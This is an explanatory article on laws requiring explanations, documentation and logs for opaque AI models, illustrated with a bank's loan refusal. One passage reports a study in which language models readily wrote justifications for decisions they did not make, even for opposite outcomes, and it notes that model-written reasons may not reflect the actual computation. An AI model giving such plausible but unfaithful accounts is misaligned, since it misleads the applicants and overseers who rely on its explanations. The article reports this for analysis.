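# Legal duties to explain and document AI models that cannot be fully explained

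## What there is to explain about a large AI model

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text and produces text. Several laws now require the companies that build or use such models to give reasons for automated decisions, document how a model was developed, and record what an AI system does in use. But nobody can yet fully explain how a large model produces its outputs, and developers write down only part of how they made it. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives this opacity as one reason for having a general EU law on AI. It is "often not possible to find out why" a system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

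Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank feeds her application form and six months of account statements to a language model, which returns a paragraph rating her a poor risk. A loan officer reads the paragraph and refuses the loan. This example is invented, and cases like it may still be uncommon. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of the EU banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, but it counts fraud detection among the most common uses and gives no figure for loan decisions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, calls the opacity of these models "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessment, on the grounds that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable.

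At least four parties might want an explanation of the refusal, and each would ask about something different. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down, so her question is about one output, the paragraph on her application, and what in the application led to it. The bank wants to know how far to trust the model with the next thousand applicants. That depends on the model's inner workings, and on whether the computation tracks ability to repay or only something that goes along with it, such as a way of writing. A regulator may ask about the model's development, including what data and tests the developer used. An investigator who arrives after a complaint will ask about the model's use on the day of the refusal, including which version was running, what text went in, what came out, and whether the officer changed anything.

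Answering one of these questions may not help answer another. For example, a perfect record of the day would satisfy the investigator, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

The usual term, explainability, covers all of these without distinguishing them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition. US bank regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which concerns the model's inner workings. Under the OECD's definition, people affected by a system's result should get easy-to-understand information on how the system reached it. IBM uses interpretability for understanding a model's inner workings and explainability for giving reasons for an output. The paper also cites advice from the international body of insurance supervisors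 that auditors and supervisors need more technical detail than policyholders do.

For the legal duties, the most useful sense of "explanation" is an account of why a model gave a certain output or has a certain tendency. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. The distinction matters because a language model will write fluent reasons for anything on request, and they can sound plausible without matching the computation.

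### Explanation, disclosure, documentation and logging

A company can tell people a good deal about an AI system, and keep thorough files on it, without explaining anything it does.

Disclosure means passing on a fact about the system. A transparency duty is a legal duty to disclose, whether to the public, a customer, an affected person or a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. If the bank's website carries such a notice, its customers learn that fact but get no reasons, and the bank can display the notice without keeping any file or record.

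Technical documentation is the file on a model's design, data, training and testing that its developer must keep for regulators. The file can be complete even if no one reads it. It contains nothing about a particular applicant, because the developer finished it before she applied.

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received and did while in use. The log for the loan might show that at 10:42 the model received 9,000 words and returned the words "poor risk", but it would not show why the model returned them.

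An explanation can exist without being disclosed, documented or logged. Suppose an analyst at the bank reruns the application several times, changing one line at a time, and finds that a four-month gap between jobs changes the rating. She now has a partial explanation of that output. If she tells nobody, writes nothing down and runs the test on a machine that keeps no log, the bank could not show next year that it ever had one.

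### How developers make a large model

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions of them, and some have more than a trillion. The computer splits incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs a fixed series of calculations on them with the parameters to get a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produced the words "poor risk" this way.

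Developers find good values for the parameters in roughly four stages: collecting data, pretraining, later training and testing. Whatever they save along the way makes up the development record. Companies rarely publish what they keep, and habits differ, but in ordinary engineering practice teams tend to keep the files they need for the next stage, and not the reasons for their choices or the material they rejected.

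Building a model starts with data. A team gathers text from copies of the web, books, computer code and licensed collections, and often adds text written by other models. Software then removes duplicates, spam, unwanted languages and pages that score badly on an automatic quality test. Nobody reads more than a tiny sample. The team normally saves the finished dataset, because training reads from it, and the filtering code, because programmers routinely keep successive versions of their code. The team usually doesn't keep the discarded pages or a record of the reason for the quality cut-off. It may therefore be impossible to establish later whether the filter removed most writing in the applicant's dialect. Running the collection code again does not solve this, because the web will have changed.

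Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing in a typical large model. The parameters start as random numbers. The program shows the model a passage, has it predict each next token, and measures the error by a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that really came next)

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gave it a probability of 0.5. The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

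Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Engineers estimate it at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations.

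Runs of this size last weeks or months and machines fail, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at one moment in training. Checkpoints would be a valuable history of how the model changed, but teams commonly delete most of them because they take up so much storage. The parameters of the 100-billion model fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint from which training can resume also holds other running totals, and with a common training method it takes around 1.4 terabytes, so a hundred would take 140 terabytes. Teams commonly keep the final parameters, the settings file and a chart of the loss. The exact order in which the model saw the data is lost unless someone arranged to save it. If the loss jumps and an engineer restarts the run and skips some of the data, a chat message may be the only record of why.

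A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions or assess loans, developers train it further on examples of good answers written by people or other models. People or automatic graders also score the model's attempts, and the training program adjusts the same parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team usually keeps the final set of examples and the resulting parameters, but can easily lose earlier versions of the instructions to graders, abandoned variants of the model, and the millions of attempts it produced.

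Developers test the model throughout this process. They run it on standard sets of questions and try to provoke harmful answers, and if the results are bad, they change the data or the feedback. They keep the scores of the version they release, often because they publish them. They are much less likely to keep the results for versions they rejected, or any record of the informal tests that led them to reject those versions, although these would show why the released model is the way it is.

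### Why nobody wrote the behaviour

In an older lending program, a programmer might have typed a rule that refuses any loan whose repayments exceed 40% of income. The rule has an author and a date, and anyone who can read the code can find it. A language model's training code contains no such rule. It fetches text, computes the loss and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, and it would run unchanged on a collection of recipes. If the trained model marks people down for a gap between jobs, that tendency is spread across a great many of those parameters. No engineer typed it, and the engineers may not know it is there.

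Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares developers to gardeners. Developers choose the network's general design, the broad type of data and the training method, as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, but they do not determine the exact structure that results.

The comparison understates how much people do write. People write the instructions to graders and the prompt in which the bank tells the model how to assess applicants. An investigator can request and read both. But these documents record what somebody wanted the model to do, and testing is needed to find out whether it does so.

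### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains the broadest set of duties covering this material and divides them by role. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the loan case, the bank is the deployer. The provider of the credit tool may be a software firm, or the bank itself if it built the tool in-house, and the language model inside the tool may come from another company.

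The Act has separate rules for that inner component. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and it becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further parts such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. Every provider of such a model must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have further duties on safety and security if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The 100-billion-parameter example would just cross that threshold. The Commission can demand information about these most advanced models and access to test them, fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual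 turnover, and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

High-risk systems are AI systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, exam marking and credit, or for safety functions in regulated products. The classification depends on the system's purpose, not the size of its model. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a system as high-risk if it scores a person's creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, but not if it only helps her fill in the form or handles her complaint afterwards without reassessing her. The bank's model rates applicants, so it is high-risk even though an officer takes the final decision. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines,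 a general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them.

The duties take effect in stages, on dates listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act allows extra time for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 (lawyers may call these legacy models).

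| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for legacy models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed those dates because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. It also limits how far the rules cover older systems. If a private bank puts its loan tool into service before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only if the tool's design changes significantly on or after that date. Replacing the language model inside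 it might well count as such a change. Until the high-risk rules apply, the applicant's claim to reasons rests on other laws, some of them much older than the Act.

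## The duty to give a person reasons for a decision

In the EU, that claim rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR uses the term "controller" for the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, which is the bank in the loan example.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

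Under the right of access in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to automated decisions covered by Article 22 can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words to require controllers to give people this information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data.

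Recital 71, a passage of the preamble, lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards that people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, and this one set off a long dispute.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, which argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction. Someone could then ask which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

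Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the binding text only entitles people to general information about how a system works, not to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 22 doesn't list explanation among its safeguards, and the omission looks deliberate because the European Parliament had proposed including it. They also argued that companies give the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, so "the logic involved" in those articles cannot mean the reasons for that decision. Article 15 uses the same phrase, which suggests it has the same meaning there. On this reading, the bank could send every applicant the same leaflet about its model.

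Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so she must be able to use it to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explanations of a system can be so clearly separated from explanations of individual decisions. Someone who knows how a scoring system treats each input, and knows her own inputs, can work out why she got her score.

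That works for a points score, but not for a large language model, even for someone who has all its parameters.

### How the EU's highest court answered

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rules on the meaning of EU law when national courts ask it to. It addressed the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and looking at how those groups behaved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what information the agency held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made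 the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that division of labour. It held that calculating the probability that someone will repay can itself be a "decision" under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The national court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is low. Had only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a controller that makes such decisions without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains.

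In the loan example, the bank might argue that Article 22 does not apply because its officer made the decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, the officer's signature may not be enough if officers nearly always follow the model's rating. But SCHUFA was an outside agency, and the CJEU relied partly on the gap between agency and lender. That gap does not arise if the bank runs the model itself, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies to in-house scores. A high rate of agreement would not by itself show that Article 22 applies, since officers might check every file carefully and find that the model was right. The bank would need to know what officers look at before they agree with the model.

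The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a controller must tell a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

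The agency disclosed nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information the agency should disclose: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account.

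The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it reached. It relied on recital 71 and the purpose of the right of access, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. This reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used.

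Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not tell from even a complete one what had counted against them. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

"Actually applied" sets a demanding standard. The agency's account to CK did not fit the result, and the CJEU held that the agency must explain how it reached the result used in the decision. A clear and plausible account of some other procedure would not be enough, so the explanation must be faithful in the sense used in the previous section. CK may still be unable to check that it is, because the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

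The judgment also rules out complexity as an excuse. But the case concerned a credit profile whose formula an expert could ask for, and the CJEU did not discuss a controller that cannot find out what principles its model applied. On a strict reading, such a controller cannot meet the duty and so should not use the model for these decisions. Whether the law should go that far is disputed.

The CJEU held that a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An agency in SCHUFA's position can therefore no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking secrecy.

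### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles an affected person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The right has several limits:

- The deployer must have based its decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, which includes credit. High-risk AI in regulated products falls outside Article 86.
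- Critical infrastructure is excluded, although it is in Annex III. The law firm Steptoe explains that this means safety components in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that these harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other EU or national laws can make exceptions.
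- Article 86 applies only so far as EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

The last limit raises the question of what Article 86 adds to the GDPR. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, raised this question shortly before the Act was adopted, but argued that the new right could still be useful. Article 86 probably adds most where a person makes the decision with real help from a model. The GDPR right depends on a decision based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 requires only that the deployer decided "on the basis of" the system's output. If the loan officer weighs the model's paragraph against her own reading of the file, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) but a good one under Article 86. SCHUFA narrowed this difference by bringing more scores under the GDPR.

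Article 86 doesn't make clear whether "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the model's output or only the bank's own reasons. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a broad reading. It says the reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet should also apply to Article 86, because both Article 86 and the GDPR use the word "meaningful". It also wants explanations to contain enough for people to spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to a regulator. BEUC has asked for official guidelines to this effect, and wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. These proposals go well beyond the text of Article 86, which mentions neither data quality nor human oversight.

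It is also unclear when the right starts. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. The more natural reading is that applicants cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, though this is not explicit in the text.

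### Principal reasons under US credit law

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing an account, must send the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell her how to get one. This duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

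The statement must give the principal reasons, and a lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too low. The official commentary on the regulation, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

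The law therefore requires less explanation than the GDPR does, though it is just as strict about accuracy. A refused applicant learns which factors mattered most, but not the procedure that led from those factors to the refusal.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) takes the position that lenders who use complex algorithms still owe specific reasons, even if they do not understand the technology well enough to give them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerns the bureau's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest reason if it is not the true one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because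 of future income. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops should give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025) reports that they were among nearly 70 guidance documents withdrawn that day. The bureau's stated aims included reducing compliance burdens and overlap with other agencies.

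The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies after the withdrawal of the circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exemption for complex models. The circulars imposed no legal requirements of their own, as the CFPB noted in the 2023 text. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to other matters, chiefly discrimination claims based on a policy's unequal effects. The withdrawal did end the bureau's public commitment to reading the law strictly where AI is involved. Lenders may reasonably expect less federal enforcement, but a court or a state attorney general could still read the law in the same way.

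### South Korea's limit of technical feasibility

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows for cases where a full explanation is not possible. Article 3 sets out the principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind its final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Article 34 makes this a duty for businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. They must draw up and carry out a plan to explain the result and the main criteria used to reach it, and to give an overview of the training data. This duty also applies only as far as is technically feasible.

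None of the EU or US rules above gives an applicant this overview of training data. But the Article 34 duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it, so a bank that only uses a finished tool may count as a user and owe nothing under it. The government has said that it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

The feasibility limit spares companies a duty that nobody can perform and gives them less reason to invent an explanation, but a company that chooses a more opaque model may owe its customers less. Whether it does depends largely on whether "feasible" refers to the model the company chose or to the models it could have chosen, and the Act's wording does not settle this. Under the CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet, by contrast, complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining the decision.

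### A points score and its reasons

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference between these duties. Suppose the bank uses a traditional points score instead of a language model and lends to anyone with 150 points or more. The applicant earns €2,500 a month after tax and already pays €550 a month on other debts. The €15,000 loan would cost another €300 a month, bringing her total repayments to 34% of her income.

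| Factor | Her figure | Her points | Maximum | Average for applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 3 months | 5 | 40 | 28 |
| Repayments as a share of income | 34% | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Days overdrawn in the past six months | 11 | 20 | 45 | 32 |
| Time at current address | 14 months | 15 | 25 | 17 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 0 | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| Total | | 135 | 235 | 152 |

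She is 15 points short. To find the principal reasons, the bank can compare her points with the average for applicants who only just passed, which is one method the US commentary accepts. She is 23 points below that average for time in her job, 12 for overdrawn days, 5 for repayments and 2 for her address. The bank could therefore list time in current job, overdrawn days and repayments relative to income, in that order. If it compared her with the maximum instead, repayments would move into second place, with a shortfall of 30 points against 25 for overdrawn days. Her score is calculated the same way in both cases, so even with a fully transparent model, the ranking of reasons depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses.

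A counterfactual explanation takes another approach and describes a change that would have reversed the refusal. To find one, the bank needs to know where the bands of its score begin:

- Six months in a job earns 20 points. With three more months, she would have gained 15 points and passed with exactly 150.
- Repayments below 30% of income earn 55 points. If she had asked for €9,900 over the same period, the new loan would have cost €198 a month. Her repayments would have come to €748, or 29.9% of her income, and her score to 165.
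- Fewer than five overdrawn days earns 45 points, which would have given her 160.

A longer time at her address would not have been enough by itself, because it could add at most 10 points.

Picking the smallest of these changes requires a common scale for months, euros and days. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They look for the altered application x′ that gets the desired result and lies closest to the real application x, and they measure the distance like this:

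d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the applicant's figure for factor k. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's figures for that factor and the median figure, so it measures how much the factor usually varies. Suppose it is 24 months for time in a job, 8 percentage points for repayments and 6 days for overdrafts. Three more months in her job is then a distance of 3/24, or 0.125. Cutting repayments from 34% to just under 30% is a distance of about 0.5, and seven fewer overdrawn days is about 1.17. The smallest change is three more months in her job, but if she needs money this week, she would probably prefer to hear that she can borrow €9,900.

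A counterfactual of this kind fits what the CJEU suggested for CK. It also reveals little of the formula, which makes it attractive to a company with trade secrets. But the applicant does not learn that her clean payment record helped her, or why six months is the cut-off. The counterfactual also does not guarantee a different decision once she has worked for three more months, since her other figures may have changed by then.

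### The same application read by a language model

Suppose the language model now receives her application form and six months of statements, as in the original example. It returns a paragraph that rates her a poor risk and mentions her short time in her job and her frequent overdrafts.

The bank can still easily give her some accurate information without knowing what happened inside the model. If it kept the text, it can tell her exactly which documents it gave the model and describe the instructions that came with them. It can also explain that the model wrote an assessment and that an officer read it and refused the loan.

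However, this model does not assign points to each factor, so the bank cannot tell her that she lost 23 points for her time in the job compared with applicants who just passed. The bank also cannot be sure which of her data made a difference. The model used every line of the statements, and a line about a pharmacy or a donation to a mosque may have affected the result without appearing in the paragraph.

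The reasons the bank can truthfully give depend on how the officer made the decision. If she went through the statements herself and refused because of the overdrafts, then "overdrafts" is a true reason, whatever the model computed. If she simply followed the rating, the bank has to look for its reasons in the model. It can truthfully report that the paragraph mentioned overdrafts, but it cannot infer that overdrafts caused the rating, because the reasons a model writes may not match what it computed.

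Asking the model to justify the refusal afterwards would be worse, because a language model can produce a justification for a decision it did not make. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) gave five language models a finished decision about hiring, medical urgency, credit or a legal risk rating, and asked only for a justification. It then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision on the same facts. The models produced explanations for both decisions.

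Veldanda also compared justifications for pairs of people who differed only in a demographic detail, such as a name that suggests a particular sex or race. In half of the pairs, the justifications differed in length by at least 13.5 words. The study treats this as evidence of unequal explanations, but its main test counts any difference in either direction, including those caused by harmless changes in wording. The result is better evidence that something besides the facts of the case affects the text of an explanation than that the models consistently give a particular group worse explanations.

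Counterfactual explanations survive the switch best, because the bank can find them by rerunning the application with one change at a time, like the analyst in the previous section. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same application may get different ratings, and one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the bank runs each version 20 times:

| Version of the application | "Poor risk" ratings out of 20 |
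|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Six months in current job | 5 |
| No overdrawn days | 12 |
| Same facts, with her covering note in more polished prose | 9 |

These numbers are also invented. Based on them, the bank could truthfully write that more time in her job would probably have changed the rating. The result for overdrafts is weaker, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. In the last row, the model appears to rate her lower because of how she writes, a factor she could hardly have guessed and the bank never asked it to consider. If the officer just followed the rating, US law would probably require the bank to disclose this factor as a principal reason. The bank might also be liable for discrimination if polished writing is correlated with national origin.

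The bank would discover the effect only if someone thought to test it. The bank can check every possible change to a points score with five factors, but an application of 9,000 words can change in more ways than anyone could try. The bank can therefore report that a certain change would probably have reversed the refusal, but never that it was the smallest such change or that nothing else mattered. The edits also have to be consistent. If the edited form gives six months in the job but the bank statements show only three salary payments, the contradiction may affect the model's decision. The results hold only for the version of the model that the bank tested, so the bank has to test the version that assessed her.

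### What each law demands

| Law | What the person must receive | Decisions covered | Does complexity reduce the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The logic: which of her data the controller used, and the procedure and principles it actually applied | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which an outside lender draws strongly | No, under Dun & Bradstreet |
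| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | The text makes no allowance for it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Refusals of credit and other adverse action, by people or machines | The text makes no allowance for it |
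| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data | High-impact AI, including loan screening | Yes, beyond what is technically feasible |

None of these laws requires a full account of the model's computation, so a bank does not break them merely because nobody can trace an application through billions of parameters. Under Dun & Bradstreet, a full account would not satisfy the duty, because the applicant could not understand it.

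The AI's role is the easiest item for the bank to explain, and on a narrow reading of Article 86, the bank could comply by adding only the officer's own reasons. The GDPR and US credit law are harder to satisfy with a language model. Under these laws, the explanation can be short and simple, but it has to be true of the decision the bank actually made. If the officer only followed the model's rating, the bank needs a way to find out which few of the thousands of facts in the file influenced that rating.

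## How faithful an explanation of a large model can be

Data scientists have had tools for explaining a model's output for about a decade. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, so the bank could run one on the loan file and get a ranked list of facts. The bank could also read the reasons the model writes or, if it has the model's parameters, try to trace the computation that produced the rating.

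### Feature attribution

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, probably the best-known of these methods, in 2017. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a model with n inputs, the rule gives input i this credit:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the others have a baseline value, such as zero or an average. The last bracket is the change in the output when input i switches from its baseline to its real value. The fraction in front weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every possible order of switching the inputs.

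Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, and an input that never changes the output must get zero. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, counts such properties as an advantage over an older method, LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

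But the division is unique only for a given baseline. For example, a lending model might have two inputs. The first is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, and the second is 1 if she has never overdrawn her account. The model approves the loan (output 1) only if both inputs are 1. An applicant with inputs (1, 1) gets the loan, and the bank wants to know how much each input contributed.

| Inputs with their real value | Output if the baseline is (0, 0) | Output if the baseline is (1, 0) |
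|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 0 | 0 |
| Account only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the formula gives the job ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, and the account also gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the job gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, and the account gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1.

Both results are valid. The baseline (0, 0) compares her with somebody who has an overdrawn account and no steady job. The baseline (1, 0) compares her with somebody who has a job like hers, so only the account can explain the difference. Similarly, the order of the principal reasons for the points score in the previous section depended on the comparison the lender used.

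Analysts often average over many baselines taken from real customers, but then the credits depend on the customers, so two banks with identical models can get different credits. Suppose 40% of a bank's customers have both a steady job and a clean account, 40% have only the job, 10% have only the clean account and 10% have neither. The job now gets a credit of 0.15 and the account 0.45.

The credits also leave out how the inputs work together. If a second model averages the two inputs, each input still gets a credit of ½ with the baseline (0, 0). But if the applicant loses her job, the first model's output falls from 1 to 0, while the second's falls only to ½. Nobody could predict this difference from the credits, but an applicant would need to know it to change the result.

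In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often identified different features as most important to the same prediction. The data scientists they interviewed tended to resolve these conflicts with personal rules of thumb. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible kinds of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves when an input changes.

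Bilodeau and colleagues recommended first deciding which question to answer, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The bank's analyst did this when she reran the application with one change at a time. Other researchers have continued to adapt attribution to language models. Palikhe and colleagues describe TransSHAP, which highlights the words that led a model to classify a tweet as positive or negative, and TextGenSHAP, which does something similar for answers drawn from a set of documents. In a comparison of TransSHAP with LIME, users slightly preferred LIME overall. Users' preferences are useful for designing a display, but people can prefer a display that is not faithful to the model.

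Language models bring two further difficulties, which Palikhe and colleagues mention for SHAP in general. The first is deciding how to remove a feature. An analyst can set a number to zero, but the word "not" in "not overdrawn" has no obvious equivalent of zero. Deleting it reverses the meaning, and replacing it with a blank gives the model a kind of text that may have been rare in its training data. The second is the amount of computing. The formula needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, which takes 32 runs for five inputs but over a million if the bank divides the loan file into 20 passages. For 9,000 separate words, the number of runs has 2,710 digits. Software therefore tries only a sample of combinations and estimates the rest.

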